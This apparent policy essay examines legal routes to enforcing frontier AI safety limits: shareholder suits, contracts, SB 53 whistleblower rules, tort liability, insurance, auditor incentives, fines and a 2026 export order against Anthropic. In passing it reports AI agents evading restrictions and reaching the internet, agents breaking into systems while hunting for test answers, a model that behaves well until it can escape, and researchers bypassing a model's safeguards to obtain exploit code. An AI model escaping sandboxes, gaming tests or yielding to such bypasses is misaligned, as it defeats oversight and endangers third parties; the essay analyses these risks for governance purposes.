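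OpenAI's rule that safety decisions must consider only its mission is stricter on paper, because it rules out profit as a lawful reason for a risky release. But the board could sincerely argue that staying ahead of careless rivals serves the mission, and a judge would struggle to find that no reasonable person could agree.

Even a successful suit would be unlikely to produce large damages, because directors without a conflict of interest are usually not personally liable for such decisions. A more realistic outcome would be a court order requiring the directors to reconsider.

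Bostrom suggests that other countries' governments could sue in American courts if a public benefit corporation neglects its mission. He lists this separately from buying shares, but under Delaware law a government would have to buy shares before it could sue. That would be easy in his model, because he wants foreign governments and their citizens to invest, perhaps up to 20% of the company for any one country. The government would probably have to buy its shares before the decision it wants to challenge, because Delaware generally requires shareholders who sue on a company's behalf to have owned shares when the decision was made.

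Governments might be better plaintiffs than other shareholders. A fund with a 2% stake in an $852bn company would lose about $1.7bn if a court-ordered delay cut the share price by a tenth, which would put off most investors. A government could rationally accept that loss because it is also responsible for protecting its people from an engineered epidemic and would pay much of the cost of treating those who fell ill. But the court would judge the directors' decisions by the same lenient test, and the government would be asking an American court to slow down a company that Washington may regard as a national asset. Bostrom's suggestion therefore gives foreign governments a way to demand explanations from a company but very little power to stop it.

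### Promises made to someone else

A contract can be much more precise than a corporate mission. For instance, a developer could promise a cloud provider not to start a training run above a certain size without an outside safety review. If the developer broke the promise, the provider could sue for damages, or ask the court to enforce the promise if damages would be inadequate.

Members of the public usually could not sue to enforce limits that a developer had accepted in a contract. Courts let outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties meant to benefit them, not if they would merely happen to benefit. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court required that the contract would in fact benefit the outsider, that providing this benefit was a motivating purpose of the parties, and that letting the outsider sue fits the contract's aims and the parties' reasonable expectations.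 The court held that an employee who said she had been underpaid could not sue the payroll company her employer had hired, even though it had calculated her wages.

An older California case, *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), involved a promise more like a safety promise. Companies had taken federal money and promised the government that they would train and employ disadvantaged residents of East Los Angeles. Residents sued when the jobs did not appear. They lost because the court thought the government had bought a public benefit and had not meant to give each resident a legal claim. Members of the public would be in much the same position if a developer broke a safety promise to a public body. Such promises could include OpenAI's undertakings to attorneys general.

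The parties to a contract can name an outsider who may enforce it, which could be an independent body like the one Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. Without such a clause, enforcement depends on whoever signed, and a cloud provider has little reason to stop training runs because it earns money from them.

### A statute without private plaintiffs

SB 53 gives the public no right to sue, so the Midas Project could not take its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex to court.

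California's Unfair Competition Law may offer a way to enforce SB 53 through private lawsuits. It lets people who have lost money or property sue over unlawful business practices, sometimes even where the law that the business broke gives them no right to sue. A customer who paid for a model because of its developer's safety framework might try such a claim, but it is unclear whether a court would allow it for SB 53. The customer could recover little more than the price paid, though the court could also issue an injunction.

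The act makes an exception for whistleblowers, who can sue if the developer punishes them for reporting. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company.

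The rules of proof favour the employee. She only has to show that her report contributed to the punishment, and the developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A court can order the retaliation to stop while the case continues, and can make the developer pay her legal fees if she wins.

These whistleblower protections might get an engineer her job back if she lost it for warning about an unsafe test, but the court would have no reason to stop the test. Her lawsuit helps prevent harm only if someone with power over the model acts on what she reported. An engineer outside the safety team may not qualify for these protections, although California's general whistleblower law might cover her. In late May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI was the first to notice agents reaching the internet, so information from employees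 could matter a great deal.

### Liability for accidents

The remaining route, tort law, is open to far more people. It lets people claim compensation for wrongful injury, including from the developer of a model that harmed them. The victim must usually show negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. For a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, courts impose strict liability, which means the defendant must pay however careful it was.

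The economic case for liability is that if a developer expects to pay for all the harm it causes, it will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Legislators would not need to know what those precautions are, which would answer many of the objections to fixed triggers.

The economist Steven Shavell set out when this works in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability deters worse than regulation when:

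- the regulator knows at least as much about the risk as the company does
- the company could not pay for all the harm it might cause
- the company might escape a suit, because the harm is widely spread, appears late or is hard to trace

Shavell also argued that liability is often cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, whereas regulators have to inspect careful and careless companies alike. Since some conditions can favour liability and others regulation, he thought the best policy would often use both.

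Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability over regulation. But the worst accidents would cause more damage than any developer could pay for, which favours regulation.

### When the harm is larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10tn of harm, and its developer is worth $500bn (all figures here are invented). The expected harm is 1% of $10tn, or $100bn, so a $20bn precaution that removed the risk would be worth its cost to society.

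The developer sees a different sum. It can lose no more than it has, so its expected loss is 1% of $500bn, or $5bn. Paying $20bn to avoid that would be bad business. In general, if p is the chance of harm, H its size and A the developer's total worth, a developer that considers only liability will pay for a precaution that removes the risk if

**cost of precaution < p × (H or A, whichever is smaller)**

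Here the developer would have to be worth more than $2tn before it chose the $20bn precaution for its own sake.

| Size of the harm | Expected harm at a 1% chance | Most the developer can expect to lose | Precautions it wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $0.2bn | $0.2bn | None |
| $500bn | $5bn | $5bn | None |
| $2tn | $20bn | $5bn | Those costing $5bn to $20bn |
| $10tn | $100bn | $5bn | Those costing $5bn to $100bn |

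Liability may therefore work quite well for accidents that are serious but affordable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether frontier developers could pay about $20bn, most or all of which insurers could feasibly cover. OpenAI's valuation in the spring of 2026 was more than 40 times that amount. A valuation is not cash and might collapse after a disaster, but the owners of such a company still have a lot to lose. A smaller developer worth $1bn would be unable to pay long before the damages reached $20bn.

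Liability may add almost nothing to a developer's incentive to prevent a catastrophe. A developer whose model killed thousands of people would probably lose its customers and its licence to operate even if nobody sued. If the company is worth $500bn and the chance of such a catastrophe is 1%, its owners already face a 1% chance of losing the full $500bn, and a lawsuit couldn't add to that loss.

### Proving that the model did it

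A victim must also prove that the developer caused the harm, usually by showing that this is more likely than not. That is easy when an agent breaks into a company's servers and leaves logs, but much harder when a person uses a model to help with a crime.

A group planning a biological attack might have a 10% chance of success alone and a 15% chance with a model's help. Among such attacks that succeed, the model made the difference in a third (5 out of 15), and the rest would have succeeded anyway. Courts usually require victims to show that the model more likely than not made the difference, so a court applying this test should find against them every time. The developer would pay nothing even though its model raised the chance of success by half. It would have to pay only if the model more than doubled that chance.

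Developers can also argue that the attackers could have used another company's model, or that the attackers' own crime is the real cause. Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules for proving causation when victims plainly deserved compensation. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let women injured by a drug their mothers had taken claim damages from its manufacturers in proportion to market share, because nobody could tell which company had made which pills. Market share worked as a measure because the pills were practically identical. AI models can differ greatly in how readily they help an attacker, so dividing damages this way would make careful developers pay for harm involving careless developers' models.

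Negligence law also limits liability to harms of a foreseeable kind. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that nobody would have expected an agent researching skin medicines to break into the Medicare portal. That argument is weaker because OpenAI's staff had seen other agents evade their restrictions weeks earlier, and every published incident weakens it further. Safety frameworks also weaken it, since a developer that tests its models for cyberattack skills has shown in writing that it foresaw cyberattacks.

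The threat of having to pay damages could not deter a developer from risking an AI catastrophe that killed everyone or destroyed the courts, because no one could bring a case afterward. People could in theory sue beforehand, because courts can forbid conduct that threatens serious harm. But a federal court would require an actual or imminent injury to the plaintiff, and a small chance of disaster that everyone shares is unlikely to qualify.

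Current cases offer limited guidance. Murray and Andhov counted dozens of suits pending against OpenAI in May 2026, over matters ranging from copyright to a death. The case that has done most to test causation was brought against Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company that isn't a frontier developer. Megan Garcia sued them in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including that the app was a defective product. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and other families.

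That ruling suggests that developers can't rely on judges to throw out such claims at the start. But it only allowed Garcia's case to proceed, and because the case settled, no court will rule on whether the chatbot caused the death. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so few produce public findings or precedents. Developers can learn from settlements that injuries are expensive, but they can't learn how much care the law requires.

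### Making near misses expensive

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes reforming liability law. Among other changes, courts would apply strict liability to the distinctive dangers of advanced AI and interpret foreseeability more broadly. A harm would count as foreseeable if it came from a known general danger, such as a model pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, even if nobody could have predicted the details. That seems reasonable because only the developer can investigate such dangers in advance.

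His boldest idea addresses the judgment-proof problem, which arises when a catastrophe would be too large for a developer to pay for. He proposes that courts charge developers for that risk when a smaller accident happens. If a model caused a modest accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, its developer would owe punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss.

In the earlier example, the developer will buy the precaution only if going without it carries an expected loss of $20bn, and the possible catastrophe accounts for only $5bn of that. Suppose that without the precaution there is also a 10% chance of a near miss that does $1bn of damage. Punitive damages of about $150bn for that near miss would add $15bn to the expected loss, bringing it to the required $20bn. The threat is credible because the developer could pay $150bn.

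The calculation works only if near misses are common enough. If the chance of one were only 2%, the damages would have to reach $750bn, which the developer again could not pay. Courts would have no near miss to penalise if the danger gave no warning, as with a model that behaves well until it can escape for good.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that the proposal would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages, would require a major change across tort law, and might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. The last objection is serious because the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. In the example, the award is 150 times the compensation. An award of nine times would be $9bn. At a 10% chance, that adds only $0.9bn to the developer's expected loss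 and leaves it at about $6bn, far less than the $20bn the precaution costs. A legislature might help by writing the formula into a statute, so that developers had fair notice of it, but the courts could still strike it down.

The same paper doubts that developers would know what to do in response to the damages. A jury would have to estimate how close a small accident had come to being a huge one. For the attack on Hugging Face, jurors would have to estimate how likely it was that agents hunting for test answers could have done $10tn of damage, and experts' estimates would differ by factors of a thousand. The victim also has to want to sue, and a company that relies on frontier developers for business may prefer to settle quietly.

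Less predictable damages can make insurance harder to get. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reports that by the 1980s American liability law had become so uncertain that vaccine and aircraft makers, doctors and day-care providers, including some whose products or services made people safer, could not afford insurance and sometimes could not get it at all.

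### Requiring developers to carry insurance

Compulsory insurance addresses the judgment-proof problem by ensuring there is money to pay damages. Consider a developer worth $1bn whose model has a 1% chance each year of causing $20bn of harm. Without insurance, the developer expects to lose $10m a year and will ignore any precaution that costs more. If the law made it insure against the full $20bn, a fair premium would be $200m a year, and the developer would spend $50m on a precaution that halved the premium.

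The same policy changes little for a developer worth $500bn, which could have paid the $20bn anyway. And no insurer could cover $10tn. Compulsory insurance can therefore cover damages that a small developer couldn't pay after a moderate disaster, but not those from the catastrophes that most worry advocates of binding limits.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes liability rules for AI developers modeled on those for nuclear power. For a defined class of critical accidents, the developer would be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Its liability would also be exclusive, meaning victims could not sue other companies in the supply chain. Damages would be capped at a fixed sum. Strict and exclusive liability would avoid much of the litigation over who was at fault, and insurers would know the most they could lose because of the cap.

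The paper rejects the objection that a liability cap would favor reckless developers, because bankruptcy already limits what anyone can pay. That reasoning holds if the cap is close to the developer's total worth, but a low cap would weaken the incentive to avoid a catastrophe. If the law capped the liability of a developer worth $500bn at $20bn, the developer's expected loss from a 1% chance of catastrophe would fall from $5bn to $0.2bn.

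*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government cover what private insurers can't and charge each developer according to the risk it creates. Developers would pay for that risk every year, rather than only after a near miss or a jury verdict. The government could not compensate anyone for human extinction either, as the paper concedes, but it could still charge developers for the risk. Like a private insurer, the government would have to distinguish careful developers from careless ones, because charging both the same premium would give neither a reason to spend money on safety.

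## Whether auditors and insurers can enforce limits

An insurer can charge careless developers more only if someone can tell which ones are careless. Governments could check this themselves, but most recent laws and proposals give the work to private auditors. Dean Ball proposed the most ambitious of these schemes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

### Letting private regulators compete

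Ball thinks a single government regulator for AI would have bad incentives. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, so officials would tend to defer to them. He also worries that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, all of whom may lose work to AI, could lobby a single agency with power over every model. For example, a profession might persuade the agency to require a licensed member of the profession to review any AI output that competes with its services. Ball wants elected legislators to settle such conflicts openly.

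He doubts that an agency could do the job well in any case. Regulators will probably need advanced AI to oversee advanced AI, and governments adopt new technology slowly. Congress also might not provide the money. The bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips often had support from both parties but lacked funds and relied on outdated computer systems. Developers may also refuse to share sensitive information with an agency that could use it against them.

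Ball's objection to liability mainly concerns misuse by customers. People can't sue a phone company over fraud committed on its lines, and he regards AI as a similar platform. Courts ask whether a harm was foreseeable, but intelligence is involved in everything people do, so few misuses of artificial intelligence would be clearly unforeseeable. Victims also tend to sue whoever has the most money. A Chinese startup built its agent Manus partly on an Anthropic model, and if the agent had harmed someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target however little it had contributed. Roughly half the money paid out in American tort cases goes to lawyers and other costs, compared with about 15% in the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

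His alternative has five main parts:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses several private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards, and developers may apply to whichever body they prefer, or to none.
3. The body audits every developer it certifies once a year.
4. Victims cannot sue a certified developer in tort over someone else's misuse of its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
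5. The body can withdraw a developer's certificate, and the commission can withdraw the body's licence.

Competition among the bodies is supposed to keep costs down and let them try different methods. It could also lead every developer to choose the most lenient body. Ball answers that when a body loses its licence, all the developers it certified lose their legal protection at once. A careful developer would avoid a lax body because another client's accident could leave the careful developer exposed to lawsuits.

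That threat would be more credible if there were hundreds of frontier developers. If three of the largest used the same body, the commission might hesitate to expose all three. In accounting, a criminal conviction destroyed the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 and left four large firms. Many observers think American prosecutors settled with KPMG in 2005, instead of putting it on trial, because they feared losing another.

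Ball's scheme also doesn't create a binding limit, because developers can leave. A developer will meet a private body's standards only if doing so costs less than the body's protection is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that the protection saves a developer $1bn a year in expected damages. The developer will accept a standard that costs it $300m a year, but if the body demands a delay that costs $10bn, the developer will give up its certificate and release the model. Since a developer can't pay out more than it is worth, the protection stops becoming more valuable once the possible damages exceed that amount.

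The protection sensibly would not cover a developer whose own model escaped during testing, so OpenAI would still have been open to claims over the attack on Hugging Face. Ball also suggests a weaker version that stops above a set amount of harm, such as $500m of property damage. That would keep the threat of a lawsuit for the largest accidents but give developers less reason to join.

ARI rejects the bargain and wants compliance with a federal regime to give developers neither immunity nor a presumption in their favour. It also argues that a market of independent private checkers doesn't exist yet, so the government should do the checking first, hand it over gradually to approved firms, and keep the power to act when they fail. That order seems right, because the commission in Ball's plan would have no broad power to make rules. If the first private bodies set weak standards, no public official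 could simply replace those standards with better ones.

### What lawmakers and companies set up in 2026

California's SB 813 started out close to Ball's plan. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, sponsored the bill. The bill tracker LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* indicates that an early version could have shielded certified developers in civil lawsuits. As it stood in July 2026, the bill would instead have set up a seven-member commission to publish safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

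The act that the governor signed on 9 September, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". It doesn't require developers to hire one, and it contains neither the shield nor the commission. If someone sues a developer that has passed an audit, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

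A companion act, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the official summary, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone selling an AI audit covered by the act in California must first register with the state from 2029. A registered auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if a financial interest would likely impair the auditor's independence. The state can deregister auditors who break the rules and refer them to the Attorney General. An earlier version would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the company, but the summary of the final act mentions no such wait.

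California has thus regulated AI auditors without requiring frontier developers to use them. An early version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits, but legislators removed the requirement. The Assembly committee attributes the repeated failure of such requirements to business groups' complaint that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and had no shared procedures or professional rules. The two new acts start to address that complaint. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the acts are a first step towards audit requirements.

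Illinois has enacted such a requirement, which takes effect in 2028. The developer hires and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version of the bill filed in May, bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require it to read them on site and can limit its notes. Under the amendment, the state receives a redacted report, but according to National Law Review, the enacted law gives officials the full report.

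An Illinois auditor that finds a violation can only report it. The Attorney General can then seek a penalty of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones, far below the $7bn needed to make a developer pause in the earlier example.

A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require more of auditors. According to the Assembly committee, a federal centre would license them, and each large developer would hire one twice a year to assess whether the developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer had followed it. The centre could refer the auditor's findings to the US Attorney General.

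In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also promised outside evaluations and a board committee to review reports on their internal controls. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

That same month, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI said it would match the promise. An embedded evaluator could notice a problem, such as the unauthorised internet traffic at OpenAI in May, on the day it arose, whereas a yearly auditor might read about it months later. But Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the evaluators would have neither independent funding nor the power to order a stop. The law that Anthropic proposed in June would give them more independence. It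 would let them publish their disagreements with a developer's risk report, and Anthropic suggests paying them from government or pooled funds.

| Checker | Who chooses and pays it | What it may see | Can it stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's private bodies | The developer chooses a licensed body, and private money pays | Whatever the body's standards require | No, but it can end the developer's legal protection |
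| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary, perhaps only on site | No |
| California's verifiers and registered auditors | The developer, if it wants one | SB 813 gives no right of access | No |
| Verifiers in the draft federal bill | The developer, from a licensed list | Unredacted material, staff and records | No, but its findings can reach the US Attorney General |
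| White House accord evaluators | Presumably the developer | The accord has only broad requirements | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Presumably the developer | Roughly what employees see | No |

### Why auditors please their clients

None of these checkers can stop a training run or a release, so their influence depends on other people believing and acting on their reports. But a developer that chooses its auditor can switch to a more lenient one next year. Banning fees that depend on the audit's result doesn't remove the pressure to be lenient, because the auditor still wants the next contract.

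Let F be the future fees an auditor would lose by reporting a violation, q the chance that someone discovers a false report, and L what the auditor would lose if that happened. An auditor that cares only about money will hide the violation if

**F > q × L**

Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor would lose $20m in future fees by reporting honestly. A false report has a 10% chance of being discovered, which would cost the auditor $100m. Lying therefore saves $20m and costs $10m on average, so the auditor has a financial reason to lie. If someone regularly repeated the auditor's tests and the chance of discovery rose to 30%, lying would cost $30m on average, more than it saves. If somebody other than the developer assigned the auditor's work, the auditor would lose no fees by being honest, and even a 10% chance of discovery would be enough to make lying unprofitable.

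The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested both changes together in the Indian state of Gujarat, and published the results as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required highly polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers took 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. For those factories:

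- the researchers assigned auditors at random
- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee
- independent engineers revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% really did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported honestly only under the new ones, so their honesty evidently depended more on incentives than on character.

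The factories then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between factories. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the state regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations and could have a factory's power cut off.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the same factories got all of them. The evidence is still far better than any available on AI audits, and it is a strong reason not to let developers pick their auditors. The common fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose and the pooled funding that Anthropic suggests would both copy part of the system the experiment tested. Illinois and California have not adopted any of the parts that changed who hired the auditor.

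Gujarat's engineers had the advantage that everyone agreed how to measure soot. If an auditor reported 140 units and a second team found 300, somebody had made a mistake or lied. But METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed only in how they treated cheating. An auditor who reported the lowest to please OpenAI could defend it as a reasonable choice of method, and a second team that got a higher figure could not prove otherwise.

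Other parts of an AI audit are easier to repeat. A second team can check whether a developer ran a test it had promised, whether staff answered an alert, or whether a test environment was connected to the internet. These details matter, since an open connection helped cause Anthropic's break-ins. Random back-checks could work well for them, but a regulator can't use such checks to determine whether a model is too dangerous to release.

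A further problem is that only a few organisations can evaluate a frontier model in depth, whereas Gujarat had plenty of auditors for its hundreds of factories. If there were three such organisations, a developer would soon know them all, and each might hope to work with the developer again or see its staff hired there. One of the other two, or a government body such as CAISI, would have to do the back-check.

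Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish violations the auditors found. In Illinois, even an honest audit would change nothing if the developer had followed a weak framework.

### Insurance as a private form of regulation

An insurer has a stronger incentive than an auditor to judge risk accurately, because it loses money when it gets the risk wrong. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company sent engineers to examine the boilers it covered, and owners had to repair dangerous ones to stay insured.

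An AI insurer could ask for test results before selling a policy and charge developers with better security less. It could also write limits into the contract, such as a requirement to stop any run in which an agent reaches the internet without permission. If the developer broke that condition, the insurer could refuse to pay a claim or cancel the policy.

A rich developer could carry on without insurance, so cancelling its cover would stop it only if the law forbade training or releasing frontier models uninsured. Insurance would then be a binding limit, and insurers could change its conditions much faster than a legislature could change a statute. But competing insurers might also relax those conditions to win customers. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer that ignores the risk has about a 90% chance of going a decade without a claim for it, and a rival that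 charged the right premium would lose business throughout that time.

Boilers suited insurance because there were many of them, they failed often enough to give insurers good records, and one explosion didn't set off the rest. AI catastrophes differ in each respect. Since none has happened, an insurer can't calculate the chance of one from past claims. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a $10bn loss at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%, the fair premium is $10m by the first estimate and $100m by the second.

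Correlated claims are even harder to deal with. If an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10m claim, it will pay $100m a year on average.

| How the losses occur | Average yearly cost | Cost in a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's loss is independent | $100m | Over $200m in well under 1% of years |
| All use the same model, and it fails everywhere at once | $100m | $10bn, one year in 100 |

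In the first case, the insurer can hold a modest reserve and be nearly certain of surviving. In the second, the same premiums bring in $100m a year, but the bill could arrive in the first year. Insurers usually pass part of such risks to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers. But the broker Aon estimated reinsurers' total capital at somewhat over $700bn in 2025, and that capital also has to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Even all of it would cover only a small part of a $10tn catastrophe.

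Insurers have responded to AI risks mainly by limiting what they cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, made optional generative AI exclusions available for general liability policies from January 2026. An insurer that adopts these exclusions avoids the risk and so has no reason to inspect AI models.

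A few insurers have instead begun to cover AI risks. In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, began selling cover for losses from underperforming AI tools, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, combines a safety standard, audits against it and policies of up to about $50m. This is close to regulation by insurance, but the startup's customers are mostly companies that sell or use AI agents, and $50m is far too little to influence how OpenAI trains a model.

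Frontier developers have struggled to buy enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300m in cover for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy thought the true figure was much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large claims. According to Duball, Anthropic warned in the 2026 prospectus for its stock market listing of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. Claims that the developer can't predict are difficult for an insurer to price.

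A small policy also gives the insurer little reason to reduce the largest risks. If a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing $10tn of harm and the policy pays at most $300m, the insurer expects to lose $3m a year and would not spend more than that on prevention. It has much more reason to prevent ordinary break-ins, which are more likely and which it would have to cover in full. The conditions it sets to prevent break-ins, such as sealed test environments and prompt shutdowns, might also prevent some of the worse accidents.

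## Whether public authorities can enforce limits without arbitrary power of their own

Auditors can report a danger and insurers can charge for it, but neither can order a developer to stop, as some public officials can. Officials with that power could also stop a harmless model, favour one company or punish another, so legal limits on the regulator matter as much as limits on the developer. In 2026, state AI laws gave American officials few powers beyond small fines. The strongest restriction came from export control law, which was not written with chatbots in mind.

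### What a breach can cost

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1m for each violation of SB 53. New York and Illinois allow up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. According to ComplianceHub, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to fine the developer of a general-purpose model €15m or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

For a developer with a turnover of $40bn, 3% is $1.2bn, or about 11 days' revenue. California's $1m is about 13 minutes' revenue.

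| Authority | Maximum fine | Share of a $40bn turnover | What else it can do | Public record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | $1m per violation | 0.0025% | Perhaps seek an injunction under general business law | No penalty announced |
| New York Attorney General | $1m, then $3m | 0.0025% to 0.0075% | Perhaps the same | None, as the act starts in January 2027 |
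| Illinois Attorney General | $1m, then $3m | 0.0025% to 0.0075% | Read the full audit reports | None, as the main duties start in 2028 |
| European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15m | 3% | Demand documents, test models, restrict or recall them | No fine or restriction announced |

The maximum European fine depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so it lags behind a fast-growing company's current turnover. If a developer's turnover doubled from $20bn to $40bn, the Commission could fine it at most $600m in the second year. Even a fine based on current turnover would be at most $1.2bn, far below the $7bn needed to make the developer in the earlier example pause while its rivals continued. A $1.2bn fine would be just enough if the same limit also stopped the rivals and punishment were certain.

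A developer's total penalty in California could rise if a court found many violations. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them, so a lawyer might argue that each skipped safeguard or each day of use is a separate violation. A hundred violations could then cost a developer $100m.

State officials might also ask for injunctions under older laws. California's Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful business practice, and New York's Attorney General can act against repeated illegal acts in business. But such an injunction would only enforce the duties in the AI acts, so it could stop only a release that the developer's own framework forbade.

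The European Commission has more options. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can accept a developer's offer to fix the problem and make that offer binding. A developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel it, reduce it or increase it.

The closest US step to enforcing these laws is Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but Alabama isn't one of the three states with a frontier AI law. California's Attorney General has not said whether he is investigating the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months and the Commission had held its enforcement powers for four, so the lack of enforcement is weak evidence of how California or the Commission would treat a clear breach.

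### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a stronger promise from OpenAI before any of these AI laws took effect. Both supervise the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and either could have opposed the company's 2025 restructuring in court. OpenAI gave them undertakings, and they did not object.

The most important undertaking, as described earlier, lets the nonprofit's safety committee halt a release. It appears in both California's memorandum and Delaware's announcement.

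If OpenAI released a model that the committee had halted, California's Attorney General could take the company to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware's Attorney General could rely on her ordinary authority over charities. The nonprofit could also replace the company's directors, whom it appoints. An ordinary member of the public probably could not enforce the halt, for the same reason the residents lost in *Martinez v. Socoma*.

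But the officials can only protect the committee's power, not make the committee use it. Suppose a model fails a test for biological weapons and the committee, after discussion, lets OpenAI release it. OpenAI would have kept its undertaking, so neither official could take it to court for a breach.

There is no public record of the committee ordering a halt. Its chair testified that two requests for delay met no pushback, which is encouraging but doesn't show who would win a dispute. Neither attorney general is known to have sued to enforce the undertakings.

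The arrangement restrains officials quite well, because its terms are public and a court settles disagreements over them. It is a poor model for the industry, though, because it applies to one company. The two attorneys general had leverage only because a charity controlled OpenAI and wanted to reorganise it, which required their consent. Other frontier developers have never needed that kind of consent.

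### The export order against Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to design a voluntary system for testing powerful models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Officials were to use a classified benchmarking process to decide which models the system covered, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains.

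Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

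Accounts of what happened next conflict. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein sets out both sides in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks claimed the bypass could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

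Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June and, according to Gizmodo, had less than ninety minutes to comply. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. Anthropic cut off all users because it could not reliably check their nationality immediately. Wilfully breaking export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison, which is a much stronger reason to obey than a $1m fine.

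The department had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it now needs a licence. Such letters are a routine way to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered all foreign nationals everywhere.

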